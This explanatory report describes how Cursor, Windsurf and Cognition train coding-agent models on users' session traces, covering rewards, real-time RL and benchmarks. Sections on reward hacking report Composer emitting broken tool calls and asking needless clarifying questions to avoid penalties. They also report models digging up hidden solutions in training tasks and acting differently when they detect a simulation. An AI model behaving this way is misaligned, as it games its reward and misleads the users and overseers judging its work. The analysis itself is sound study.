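# Coding-tool companies that train their own agent models on users' sessions

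## Which companies train their own coding agents, and why?

A coding agent is software that carries out programming tasks by reading and changing a project's files and running commands, repeating these steps until the task is done. It uses a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. Several companies that grew large by selling these tools at first bought access to models from firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of them, Cursor and Windsurf, have since trained their own models, partly on records of how customers used their products. Cursor, whose legal name is Anysphere, has belonged to SpaceX since August 2026. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, acquired Windsurf in 2025.

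These companies train a model on one customer's work, and the model later acts on other customers' computers. This raises the question of who tests such models, against what standard, and how much of the results the public can see.

### One bug fix, and what it leaves behind

For example, a programmer whose online shop adds sales tax twice at checkout might type a request in her editor to fix it. The software sends the model her request along with standing instructions, some of the shop's code and a list of tools. The model replies with text that includes a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file or searches for a function. The software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues from there. After a number of these turns, the agent has edited three files and run the shop's tests, which pass. The programmer reads through the changes, keeps two and undoes the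 third because it altered a monthly report she wanted left alone.

The harness is the software that passes these messages back and forth, runs the tools and limits what the model may touch. Afterwards, the company can store a record called a session trace, which contains the request, the code, every tool call and its output, the two edits that stayed and the one that did not. Real sessions can run long. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Cursor's training, spoke of something like 50 turns. Suppliers charge for models by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. The harness resends the growing conversation at every turn, so a small repair can use far more tokens than the programmer typed.

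A company that wants to train on such traces usually starts with a base model, one that somebody has already trained, and further adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what the model writes. The work usually has two stages. In mid-training, the company continues training the model to predict the next token, now on text and code it has selected. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's model Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that a model picks up code libraries and common patterns in this stage but does not learn to tell correct code from incorrect code. It learns that in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it attempts whole tasks inside the harness. Each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward can depend on whether the shop's tests pass, on a second model's judgment, or on a user's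 reaction, such as undoing the edit.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's parameters. A company can release a new checkpoint to its users without giving it a new name, and Cursor has done so several times a day.

### Why buyers of models began to make them

An application company here means a firm whose main product is software built around language models, at first other companies' models. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains the most capable general models from scratch. The two differ in where they start. Cassano described Cursor's route as top down: start from an existing model, get something useful to users quickly, and work back towards the earlier stages of training later. He hoped that future versions of Composer would be trained from scratch too, without someone else's base model.

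Cost is the reason the companies give most readily. Cassano compared a model to a storage drive with a fixed number of bits. He argued that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside Cursor, so it can use all the space for that job and run a smaller model. He said Composer was an order of magnitude cheaper than Opus, Anthropic's large model. List prices are consistent with his claim. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens in standard mode. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* gives $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, ten times as much. But a seller can set a price below its costs, and per-token prices don't account for how many tokens each model uses on a task. Better evidence comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which measured whole tasks and ranked Composer 2.5 second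 on both cost and time.

Cognition makes a similar case. Its chief executive, Scott Wu, told Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*, that the company's own models cost less than frontier models for software engineering and code review. Wu was describing his own company's product, and the claim comes without figures.

Sonya Huang, the Sequoia interviewer, pointed out an obvious weakness in the storage-drive argument. Small specialised coding models existed years ago, and larger general models overtook them even at coding. Cassano replied that the large developers also train heavily on code, so their success is partly due to specialisation too, and that Cursor, his employer, was trying to train on more data. Cursor has since moved somewhat towards Huang's view. It wrote in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the announcement of its first model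 made with SpaceX, that it had deliberately kept the training mix broader than for Composer 2.5, including research papers and scientific problems. Cursor still sells Composer 2.5 and promises more models of that size. Specialisation looks like a sensible way to use limited computing power, but Cursor seems less likely to stick to it once it has plenty.

Speed mattered to Cursor from the beginning. In *Composer*, the company traces its first agent model to its experience with Tab, its tool for suggesting the next edit, which showed that developers want the smartest model that still responds quickly enough to keep them working. Cursor reported "frontier" coding results at four times the speed of similar models, but it ran the comparison on its own benchmark, built from requests by its engineers and researchers, and acknowledges in a footnote that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, the best models at the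 time, both did better.

Journalists and analysts suggest that companies train their own agent models to depend less on suppliers. This motive is plausible, though neither Windsurf's nor Cursor's first announcement of an agent model mentions it. As Shao observes, OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to Cognition and also sell rival agents, Codex and Claude Code. A better model from either firm improves Devin but also gives customers less reason to pay for it. Dependence hurt Windsurf more directly when Claude models disappeared from its menu during a dispute with Anthropic, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, argues that Cursor declared a state of emergency and put its own model first because coding was shifting from assistance inside an editor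 to agents that do the whole job from a terminal. This shift probably explains the urgency of Cursor's effort better than its origin, since Composer grew out of a completion model that Cursor was already training. Cognition still depends on outside laboratories even though it trains its own models. Devin combines both, and Wu presents the freedom to choose among them as an advantage.

The last motive is access to the session trace. The programmer in the example undoes the third edit in her editor, so a company that supplies only the model receives the text of the conversation but may never learn which edits survived. Windsurf based its case for training its own model on this access. Cognition's *SWE-1*, the launch announcement Windsurf wrote before Cognition owned it, argued that laboratories trained their models mainly on narrow questions, such as whether code compiles and passes a test,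 while real engineering involves a long series of unfinished states. Because the user and agent worked on what Windsurf called a shared timeline, the company could see at which steps people had to intervene, and therefore what the next model should learn. Windsurf called the combination of application, systems and models a flywheel, "something even the foundation labs themselves would be unable to have".

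That boast is out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic now run popular coding agents and can observe edits in their own products. Others who praise usage data also have a commercial interest in it. Dzhulgakov, who called it an application's most valuable asset, works for a company that helps customers train on it. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, is a more reliable source because securities law punishes material misstatements in such a document. SpaceX told investors that Cursor generates "valuable developer interaction data", including prompts, cycles of revision and decisions about software design, and that SpaceX expected access to the data to improve Grok, its own family of models. The prospectus shows what SpaceX wanted from the deal, but not how much the data improves a model.

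### Windsurf, Cursor and their buyers

Windsurf, formerly Codeium, was the first of these companies to release an agent model, SWE-1, which came out in three sizes in May 2025. Early that month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Windsurf said the largest SWE-1 model came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at reasoning about tools and cost less to run. The smallest powered instant suggestions. InfoQ's *Windsurf Launches SWE-1 Family of Models for Software Engineering* reported that the company had trained the models on user interactions from its own editor. Windsurf tested SWE-1 partly through a blind experiment on its customers, in which some users did not know which model they had, and counted how many lines of code they accepted and kept. The company admitted that a good score in this experiment did not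 surprise it, because it had built and "overfit" the model to the kinds of interaction its users had.

OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Garfinkle (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* that Google instead struck a licensing deal with the company on 11 July 2025. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) put the price at about $2.4 billion. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff for its DeepMind unit, but took no stake in the company. One obstacle for OpenAI had been that its existing agreement with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's intellectual property.

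Three days later, Cognition signed an agreement to acquire the rest of Windsurf, including its intellectual property, product, trademark and remaining team, according to Windsurf's lawyers (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). The founders and a non-exclusive licence to the technology had gone to a frontier developer, while the editor, which generated new session traces, went to another application company. Cognition had introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. By November 2026, investors valued Cognition at $48 billion, the company had announced annualised revenue above $1 billion, and 14,000 engineers at Citigroup were using Devin.

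Cursor, which launched its assistant in 2023, trained an autocomplete model before it trained agent models. This model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit at every keystroke, and by September 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described how Cursor trained Tab on whether users accepted or rejected each suggestion. Releasing a new checkpoint and collecting users' reactions took one and a half to two hours. The version released in September made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. These are Cursor's own measurements, but it could count suggestions and acceptances directly.

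Composer followed on 29 October 2025. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, wrote that day that he could find no way to call the model except through Cursor's own product, which makes it harder for outsiders to test. Composer 1.5 used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the first version. Composer 2, released in March 2026, started from an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot and added mid-training. Composer 2.5 kept the same base.

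By then the company was running short of GPUs, the chips used for training. Cassano said it had tens of thousands, while the large laboratories had millions, and that it borrowed chips from the live service when few customers needed them. In April 2026 Cursor wrote that computing power had become its bottleneck and that it would train on the data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX had bought in February. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reported that the agreement also allowed SpaceX to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. The prospectus divides the $10 billion into a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services.

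SpaceX announced on 16 June that it would exercise its option to buy Cursor, in an all-stock deal, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

Grok 4.5 came out between those dates, on 8 July. Axios wrote as though SpaceX had already acquired Cursor, but Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, more accurately called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary". Cursor says the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering how developers work and how agents act in their projects. That data therefore went into a jointly trained Grok model while Cursor was still a separate company, under a contract for computing power and collaboration.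 This timing matters to anyone whose sessions Cursor held. Grok 4.6 followed in August, and the two firms later trained Grok 4.7 together on a larger base.

Other companies besides Cursor and Windsurf shape models around a product, but firm evidence about their use of sessions is harder to find. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, builds custom models for its assistant Copilot. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub credits developer feedback with driving that work. It has also described using reinforcement learning for a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. "Feedback" could mean anything from survey answers to a log of accepted suggestions, so the word alone does not show that GitHub trains on users' sessions.

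### One case inside a frontier developer, one outside

Until the partnership of April 2026, a session trace that Cursor was free to use could improve the company's own coding models, sold inside its editor. Since then, Cursor's data has also gone into Grok, which SpaceX offers for finance and legal work as well as programming, and which competes directly with the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The purchase in August put the editor and Grok under one owner. SpaceX also provides computing capacity to Anthropic, which pays $1.25 billion a month after an initial ramp-up under agreements from May 2026, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports a similar arrangement with Google.

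Cognition remains an independent start-up that trains models for its own product and buys others from the laboratories it competes with. Any law or voluntary commitment for frontier developers can cover Cursor's newest models through SpaceX. Whether it also covers Cognition depends on whether a company counts as a frontier developer if it trains very large models but leaves the first stage of training to someone else.

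## How does a user's session become a training signal?

A session trace is a long record of messages, code and commands, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. A company therefore has to decide which of the user's actions count as approval or complaint, and how much weight to give each. Cursor has described how it does this for its autocomplete model, Tab, and its agent model, Composer. Tab's case is easier to follow because the user either presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing.

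### How Tab learns when to stay silent

A completion tool with a good model can still be annoying, because sometimes the code written so far doesn't determine what the programmer will do next, and any suggestion is a guess. One remedy is to hide weak suggestions with a separate filter, like the one Parth Thakkar found in GitHub's Copilot in 2022, according to Jackson and colleagues. That filter used 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, to score each suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that users were unlikely to accept.

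To explain the method, Jackson and colleagues use a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 0.25. At a 40% chance of acceptance the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. A model that maximises its average reward will therefore show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and otherwise show nothing. Cursor sets this threshold through its choice of rewards, and values of 0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one would move it to 50%. The model does not need to be given p. Jackson and colleagues presume that it forms some internal estimate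 of p during training. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of chances to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more, but Cursor gives no numbers for that version.

The training method is a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model chooses its actions partly at random. The rule behind it is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

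The model's parameters are θ, and J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with them. The state s is the situation the model faces, such as the code around the cursor. The action a is a particular suggestion or no suggestion. The policy π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the model chooses a in situation s, log is the natural logarithm, and R(s, a) is the reward that follows. The gradient ∇ gives, for each parameter, how fast a quantity changes as that parameter increases. E is an average over the situations users get into and the actions the current model chooses there. Cursor can estimate the right-hand side from its logs, since R comes from the user's reaction and standard software computes the gradient. Training then moves the parameters a small step in the direction of ∇J(θ).

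For example, suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability q that Tab shows a particular suggestion, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that q rises from 0 towards 1 as θ grows. When Tab shows the suggestion, the reward averages p − 0.25 and the gradient of log q is 1 − q. When Tab doesn't show it, the reward is zero. The average update is therefore q(1 − q)(p − 0.25), which raises θ if p is above 25% and lowers it if p is below 25%. Because of the factor q, the update is close to zero if Tab almost never shows the suggestion, so the model learns almost nothing about whether users would have liked it.

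That q has to come from the model being trained. After an update, the model chooses its actions with different probabilities, so logs from the previous version no longer give the right average. Researchers call data from the current version "on-policy". To get it, Cursor must release each new checkpoint to users and observe what they do, so it keeps each cycle to two hours or less.

The September 2025 version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of programming (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was that they had fewer to dismiss. A reward with a threshold should have this effect. The model got better at withholding suggestions that users would have dismissed, but the figures don't show that the code it did suggest was any better.

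### Recording and cleaning a session

An agent session has no single keypress that the software can count as a sign of success. The programmer with the sales-tax bug might keep an edit for ten minutes and then rewrite it, or accept every edit and then complain in her next message, so the software has to record more of what she does, and for longer.

Windsurf was unusually specific about what its editor recorded. Its "flow awareness" system could follow everything on the timeline shared by user and agent. At first this let Cascade, Windsurf's agent, see edits made by hand, so a user could change a few lines, type "continue", and have Cascade build on the changed version. Windsurf then added terminal output and some of the user's actions in a browser preview. The autocomplete tool drew on the same timeline, including terminal commands, copied text, searches inside the editor and the current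 conversation with Cascade.

The model can use this record immediately to give better help, because it knows what the user just did. For training, the useful part was where users had stepped in, but Cognition's launch announcement for SWE-1 does not describe a reward function. It mentions only a "training recipe" that includes unfinished work and long tasks. How a user's intervention changed the model's parameters is therefore much less clear than what Windsurf could observe.

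Raw records also need cleaning, which Cursor's accounts of Tab and Composer don't describe. Tencent has published its procedure for a completion model in *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which uses sessions from CodeBuddy, a coding tool that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used each day. When a user's editor requests a completion, the system records the code just before and after the cursor. It waits until the user edits either passage or moves to another file, then treats the code between the two passages as the answer the user settled on. A second language model trims this to the short piece the user needed when the request was made.

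Automatic checks then remove samples with invalid syntax, malicious patterns, personal data or credentials such as passwords written into the code. Tencent also cuts back on trivial completions, such as closing brackets, and on surprising ones, which often come from a user pasting in a large block. Some samples teach the model to suggest nothing. With 50,000 samples, one of these for every ten that contained code worked best. A larger share made the model withhold suggestions too often.

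Such filters don't catch everything. Cursor admitted in *An update on our recent security incident* (November 2026) that a small number of the traces it had stored for training still contained working credentials, which an attacker found.

### From reactions to a new version of Composer

Most of Composer's reinforcement learning (RL) takes place in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes isolated virtual computers in which the model works on coding tasks with the same tools as in the product, supported by a parallel copy of Cursor's own servers. The simulation has no user to object when the agent makes an unwanted change, such as altering a monthly report. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. They therefore use real-time RL, which trains the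 model on the reactions of the people using it.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from user sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns these into rewards but keeps the exact method secret. Cursor's Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced, but he would not otherwise discuss the reward signal.

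Sessions do contain good clues about whether the agent's work was good. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures that Cursor uses to judge changes to the software around the model. The Keep Rate is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's reply for signs of satisfaction, such as a request for the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as a pasted error report. In the sales-tax session, two of three edits survive, and a message such as "put the report back" would count as dissatisfaction.

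Heule and Katz present these measures as ways to compare versions of the harness, not as Composer's reward. But a Daily Dose of Data Science course chapter, which dates real-time RL to March 2026, gives kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of the reward. This is a reasonable guess, since Jackson, Trapani and colleagues confirm that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes.

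Cursor's staff have also considered signals such as whether a user switches to another model or leaves the product, according to a summary of a team discussion in ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation and Agent-Based Development Tools* (2025). The team distrusted thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because only some users press them and a thumbs-up may not mean that the task succeeded. Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, said in a talk, AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), that the company still collects these ratings and uses them to classify weaknesses to fix in future versions.

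The parameter update follows the same principle as Tab's, but the state is now a whole conversation and the action can include dozens of tool calls, which makes the signal far noisier. In simulation, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks told Sequoia Capital, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and training compares the attempts. If 12 of 16 succeed, the task was evidently manageable, and the model can clearly learn from the four failures. A live session provides only one attempt, and a satisfied user may have received excellent code, may have asked for something easy, or may just be patient. Cursor needs large batches of sessions to average out these differences, and Cassano called the process inefficient because expensive chips sit idle while Cursor waits for users' reactions.

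As with Tab, the data should come from the current model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues add a second reason: training on older data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it improves the reward. But when the current model collects data in production, its bad attempts can end up in users' projects, whereas in simulation they only waste some computing time. Cassano said the model must therefore be good before real-time RL can begin, because users would abandon a poor one and give no feedback.

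Before releasing a new checkpoint, Cursor runs it through its own test suites to check whether any abilities got significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases it through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. The full cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, a company may find it harder to test a model for safety than to check that it still writes working code.

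The basic design isn't hard to copy, though an open-source project lacks Cursor's stream of users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version with three parts: one receives requests, responses and the user's decision to accept or reject; another computes rewards; and a third updates the model.

### What the Composer 1.5 test measured

Cursor measured the effect of real-time RL on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. It reported that the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less time for responses.

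A live comparison is a better guide to what users like than a benchmark. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues don't give the number of users, the duration or a margin of error, so a reader can't tell how much of a 2% change might be due to chance. They also don't say whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. If users had been dissatisfied in 10% of follow-ups before, a relative drop of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%, while a drop of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to about 6.9%.

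The three results are also hard to separate. People may complain less because the model answers faster, even if the code is the same. Edits may persist more often because they are better or because the model attempts fewer difficult ones. If the reward includes the same quantities as the test, the test shows only that the model improved on what it was trained to improve. None of the three measures whether the surviving code was correct or secure.

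### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training in which the model learned to avoid tasks it was likely to fail.

The first involved tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid one. Composer learned to emit a broken call when it would probably fail at the task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Training encouraged broken calls without ever rewarding them, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one. When a genuine attempt at a hard task earned a negative reward, training made such attempts less likely and everything else, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

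In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This case is subtler because asking clarifying questions is often desirable.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the reward is 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit she undoes, and 0 for a question. If the model has a 40% chance of getting a difficult edit right, the expected reward for editing is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Asking a question is better by 0.2, whether or not the answer would help. If the user's answer raises the chance of success to 45%, editing still has an expected reward of −0.1, so the model does best to ask again and could keep asking without ever editing the code.

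The agent's reward works the same way as Tab's. Tab gets zero reward when it makes no suggestion, and Cursor wants it to make none when a suggestion would probably be wrong. But an agent that avoids penalties by holding back in the same way fails to do its job.

One possible repair is a penalty of 0.3 per question. This would make the 40% edit the better choice, since −0.2 beats −0.3, but it would also push the model to edit when a sensible programmer would ask. Another is to credit a question with what happens afterwards. If a good answer raises the chance of success to 70%, the later edit has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so asking first scores better than editing immediately. However, the company would have to trace a result back across several messages, which is difficult in long sessions. Cursor disclosed only that a quirk in its reward function kept the incentive from ever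 reversing, that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention, and that it changed the function to stabilise the behaviour.

### Can users catch what tests miss?

Cursor acknowledges that real-time RL gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every part of the live system, from data collection to the reward calculation, can contain a loophole. It argues that the hacks are nonetheless harder to sustain than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, which effectively turns each attempted hack into a bug report.

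Cursor's own simulations give this argument some support. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a codebase. In one, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file from a Python tool, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a library's interface. Robinson described agents that searched a project's version history for the finished solution. Cassano reported that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behave differently in it. A live project has no hidden answer to find, and the customer will probably welcome any useful code an agent finds in the version history.

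The two cases from live training are less encouraging. When Composer began to ask needless questions, the system already took users' reactions into account, but the reward function still favoured the questions. Cursor's staff discovered the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits. In the case of the broken tool calls, the pipeline discarded the sessions in which users had reason to be unhappy, so any complaints in them could not affect the reward.

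Users can also react only to what they notice, and no repair to the pipeline would change that. The programmer sees that checkout no longer adds tax twice. She may not see that the new code rounds refunds incorrectly or writes customers' addresses to a log file. If she keeps the edit, it earns the same reward as a flawless one. When code that only looks right is easier to produce, training on her reactions cannot steer the model toward correct code instead.

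Timing makes this worse. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw can go unnoticed for months. Even a user who notices a defect may leave it in the code. Dong and colleagues warn that the code a developer finally keeps may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick workaround, and that distinguishing compromises from good solutions becomes more important as models improve.

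Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That follows, but it depends on whether the reward does capture what users want. Users are probably good at catching failures that interrupt their work within the hour, but bad at catching faults that surface later or harm somebody else, such as the shop's customers. Cursor could measure how often users miss such faults by having independent reviewers examine a sample of the edits that users kept. Its account of real-time RL includes no such check.

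Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, working in the background for hours and getting feedback from the user less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. But a user who reviews several hours of work at once will probably check each line less closely.

### Sessions as text, answers and tests

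The simplest alternative to real-time RL is to use session traces as text for mid-training. A transcript of a developer working with an agent can serve as training material, just as a programming manual can. The Cursor data in Grok 4.5 included such interactions. Elon Musk described the same use of sessions for another Grok model, writing when its main training finished that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into supplementary training, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

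Mid-training doesn't separate good work from bad, so a model trained on the sales-tax session would learn to predict the unwanted change to the monthly report as well as the two useful edits, unless someone had filtered the record first.

Tencent's method uses the user's final code as the correct answer. The model sees the code before and after the cursor, and training raises the probability of the code the user eventually left in between. This carries more information than a reward, because it includes the right answer, whereas a rejection only indicates that the suggestion was wrong. At Tencent Cloud, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, but Tencent kept refining its procedure during that time, so the rise can't be attributed to any one part of it. In a more informative comparison among outside users, a model trained without session data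 had an acceptance rate of 25.01%, and one trained with it reached 37.55%. Both results measure acceptance, so they are limited by what users notice.

Cognition has used behaviour in its product to design a reward, without feeding in each customer's reaction. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling et al., 2026) describes a model that looks for bugs in recent changes. Cognition first measured how long testers of an early internal version waited before they switched to something else. It then gave the model a penalty that grew with its estimated response time, in line with the share of testers who would have switched by then. For example, if half of them had switched after 20 seconds, a 20-second answer would incur about half the maximum penalty.

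Cognition added this penalty only after the model had learned to find bugs. When Cognition trained for accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to produce fast, shallow analysis that missed real bugs. Relying on a company's own testers puts far fewer people's sessions into training and gives the company time to examine the reward before using it. But the approach depends on the habits of those testers, who may be more or less patient than customers.

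Sessions can also supply tests for the models. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor builds its benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. A tool named Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, which gives Cursor pairs of requests and solutions. The tasks are vaguer than those in public benchmarks, with a median description of 390 characters. They also need more work, as the median solution changes 181 lines, against 7 to 10 in two versions of the widely used benchmark SWE-bench. Windsurf built a similar test for SWE-1 that started from a half-finished task in an existing session and scored how well the model handled the user's next request.

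A session used for training can't also serve as a fair test. Robinson said that Cursor keeps its own codebase, the source of most CursorBench tasks, out of training. In a footnote to the Grok 4.5 announcement, Cursor disclosed that the model had accidentally been trained on an earlier snapshot of that codebase. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, and Cursor left the benchmark out of the published results. CursorBench is also one of the tests Cursor uses to decide whether to release a new Composer checkpoint.

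## What are these models built on, and how much do user sessions add?

User sessions can only refine a model that has already been trained. Most of the recent models from Cursor and Cognition are built on Kimi models from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes their parameters for others to download and train further. The table draws mainly on the companies' own announcements, and "undisclosed" marks details that an announcement omits.

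| Model | Release | Base model | Further training | Company's account of user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-1 | May 2025 | Undisclosed | Recipe for long, unfinished tasks; method undisclosed | Interactions in the Windsurf editor; amount undisclosed |
| SWE-1.5 and SWE-1.6 preview | October 2025 and March 2026 | Same pretrained model for both; name undisclosed | Reinforcement learning (RL) | Feedback from early users of 1.6; role in training undisclosed |
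| SWE-1.7 | July 2026 | Kimi K2.7 | RL | Describes a pipeline of automatically tested tasks |
| SWE-2 | September 2026 | Kimi K3 | RL | Describes simulated environments; cites user complaints about SWE-1.7 |
| SWE-2 Flash | November 2026 | Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | Mid-training, then RL | Undisclosed; lists articles, blogs, code and "other sources" |
| SWE-2.1 | November 2026 | Kimi K3 | RL | Describes a wider range of tasks and environments |
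| Composer 1 | October 2025 | Undisclosed | RL | Undisclosed |
| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | Undisclosed | Over 20 times as much RL | Real-time RL on users' reactions |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Mid-training, then RL | Agent traces supplied test questions; source of mid-training text undisclosed |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Mid-training and RL, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks | Undisclosed |
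| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Undisclosed | Joint training with SpaceX, including RL | "Trillions of tokens of Cursor data" |

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Before training Composer 2, Cursor compared three open-weight models: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. One test measured knowledge of code libraries, with questions taken from moments when an earlier Composer had to read a library's source code or search the web. Kimi answered 83.2% correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek 68.9%. DeepSeek did better at reconstructing a file after many edits and at predicting the text of Cursor's private codebase. Cursor chose Kimi for its strong overall performance and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems, and it lists no criteria related to safety.

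The prediction test uses the negative log-likelihood,

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t in the codebase and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. A lower L means better prediction. Cursor kept measuring prediction of its own code during mid-training, and the loss fell by about the same amount each time the quantity of training grew by the same factor.

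Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Cursor trained it further on data that was mostly code, first in passages of 32,000 tokens, then for a shorter phase in passages of up to 256,000 tokens to prepare it for long sessions. In a final phase, Cursor trained it on worked examples of particular coding tasks.

To test whether better prediction makes a better agent, Cursor ran an experiment on a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three copies different amounts of mid-training, then put them all through identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better earned higher rewards. This supports doing mid-training, but three copies of a small model can't show how much mid-training contributed to Composer 2.

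For the reinforcement learning itself, Cursor picked tasks to match the most common uses of its product. Usage patterns can therefore shape the training even when no user's session enters it. The model attempts each task several times, and training favours attempts that beat the group's average. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ and the average is R̄, its advantage is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

A common version of this method also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cursor left that step out because it magnifies trivial differences. Suppose four attempts all produce working code and earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.98, with the last losing a little for style. That attempt's advantage is −0.015, but dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.0087 would make it −1.73. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, each failure would get only −1, so training would penalize the style flaw more than broken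 code.

The reward also includes a penalty for effort,

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the curve's shape. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the first three units of effort cost 2 points in total. The next five units also cost 2 points, and so do the seven after that. A model therefore loses a lot by dawdling on an easy repair but comparatively little by working longer on a hard one. Cursor's reasoning is that users notice extra effort more on easy tasks. In this part of the training, users' impatience enters as a formula that Cursor's researchers wrote.

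Other rewards cover coding style, communication and unfinished to-do lists. Cursor added some of them during the run, after the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments or doing everything through the terminal.

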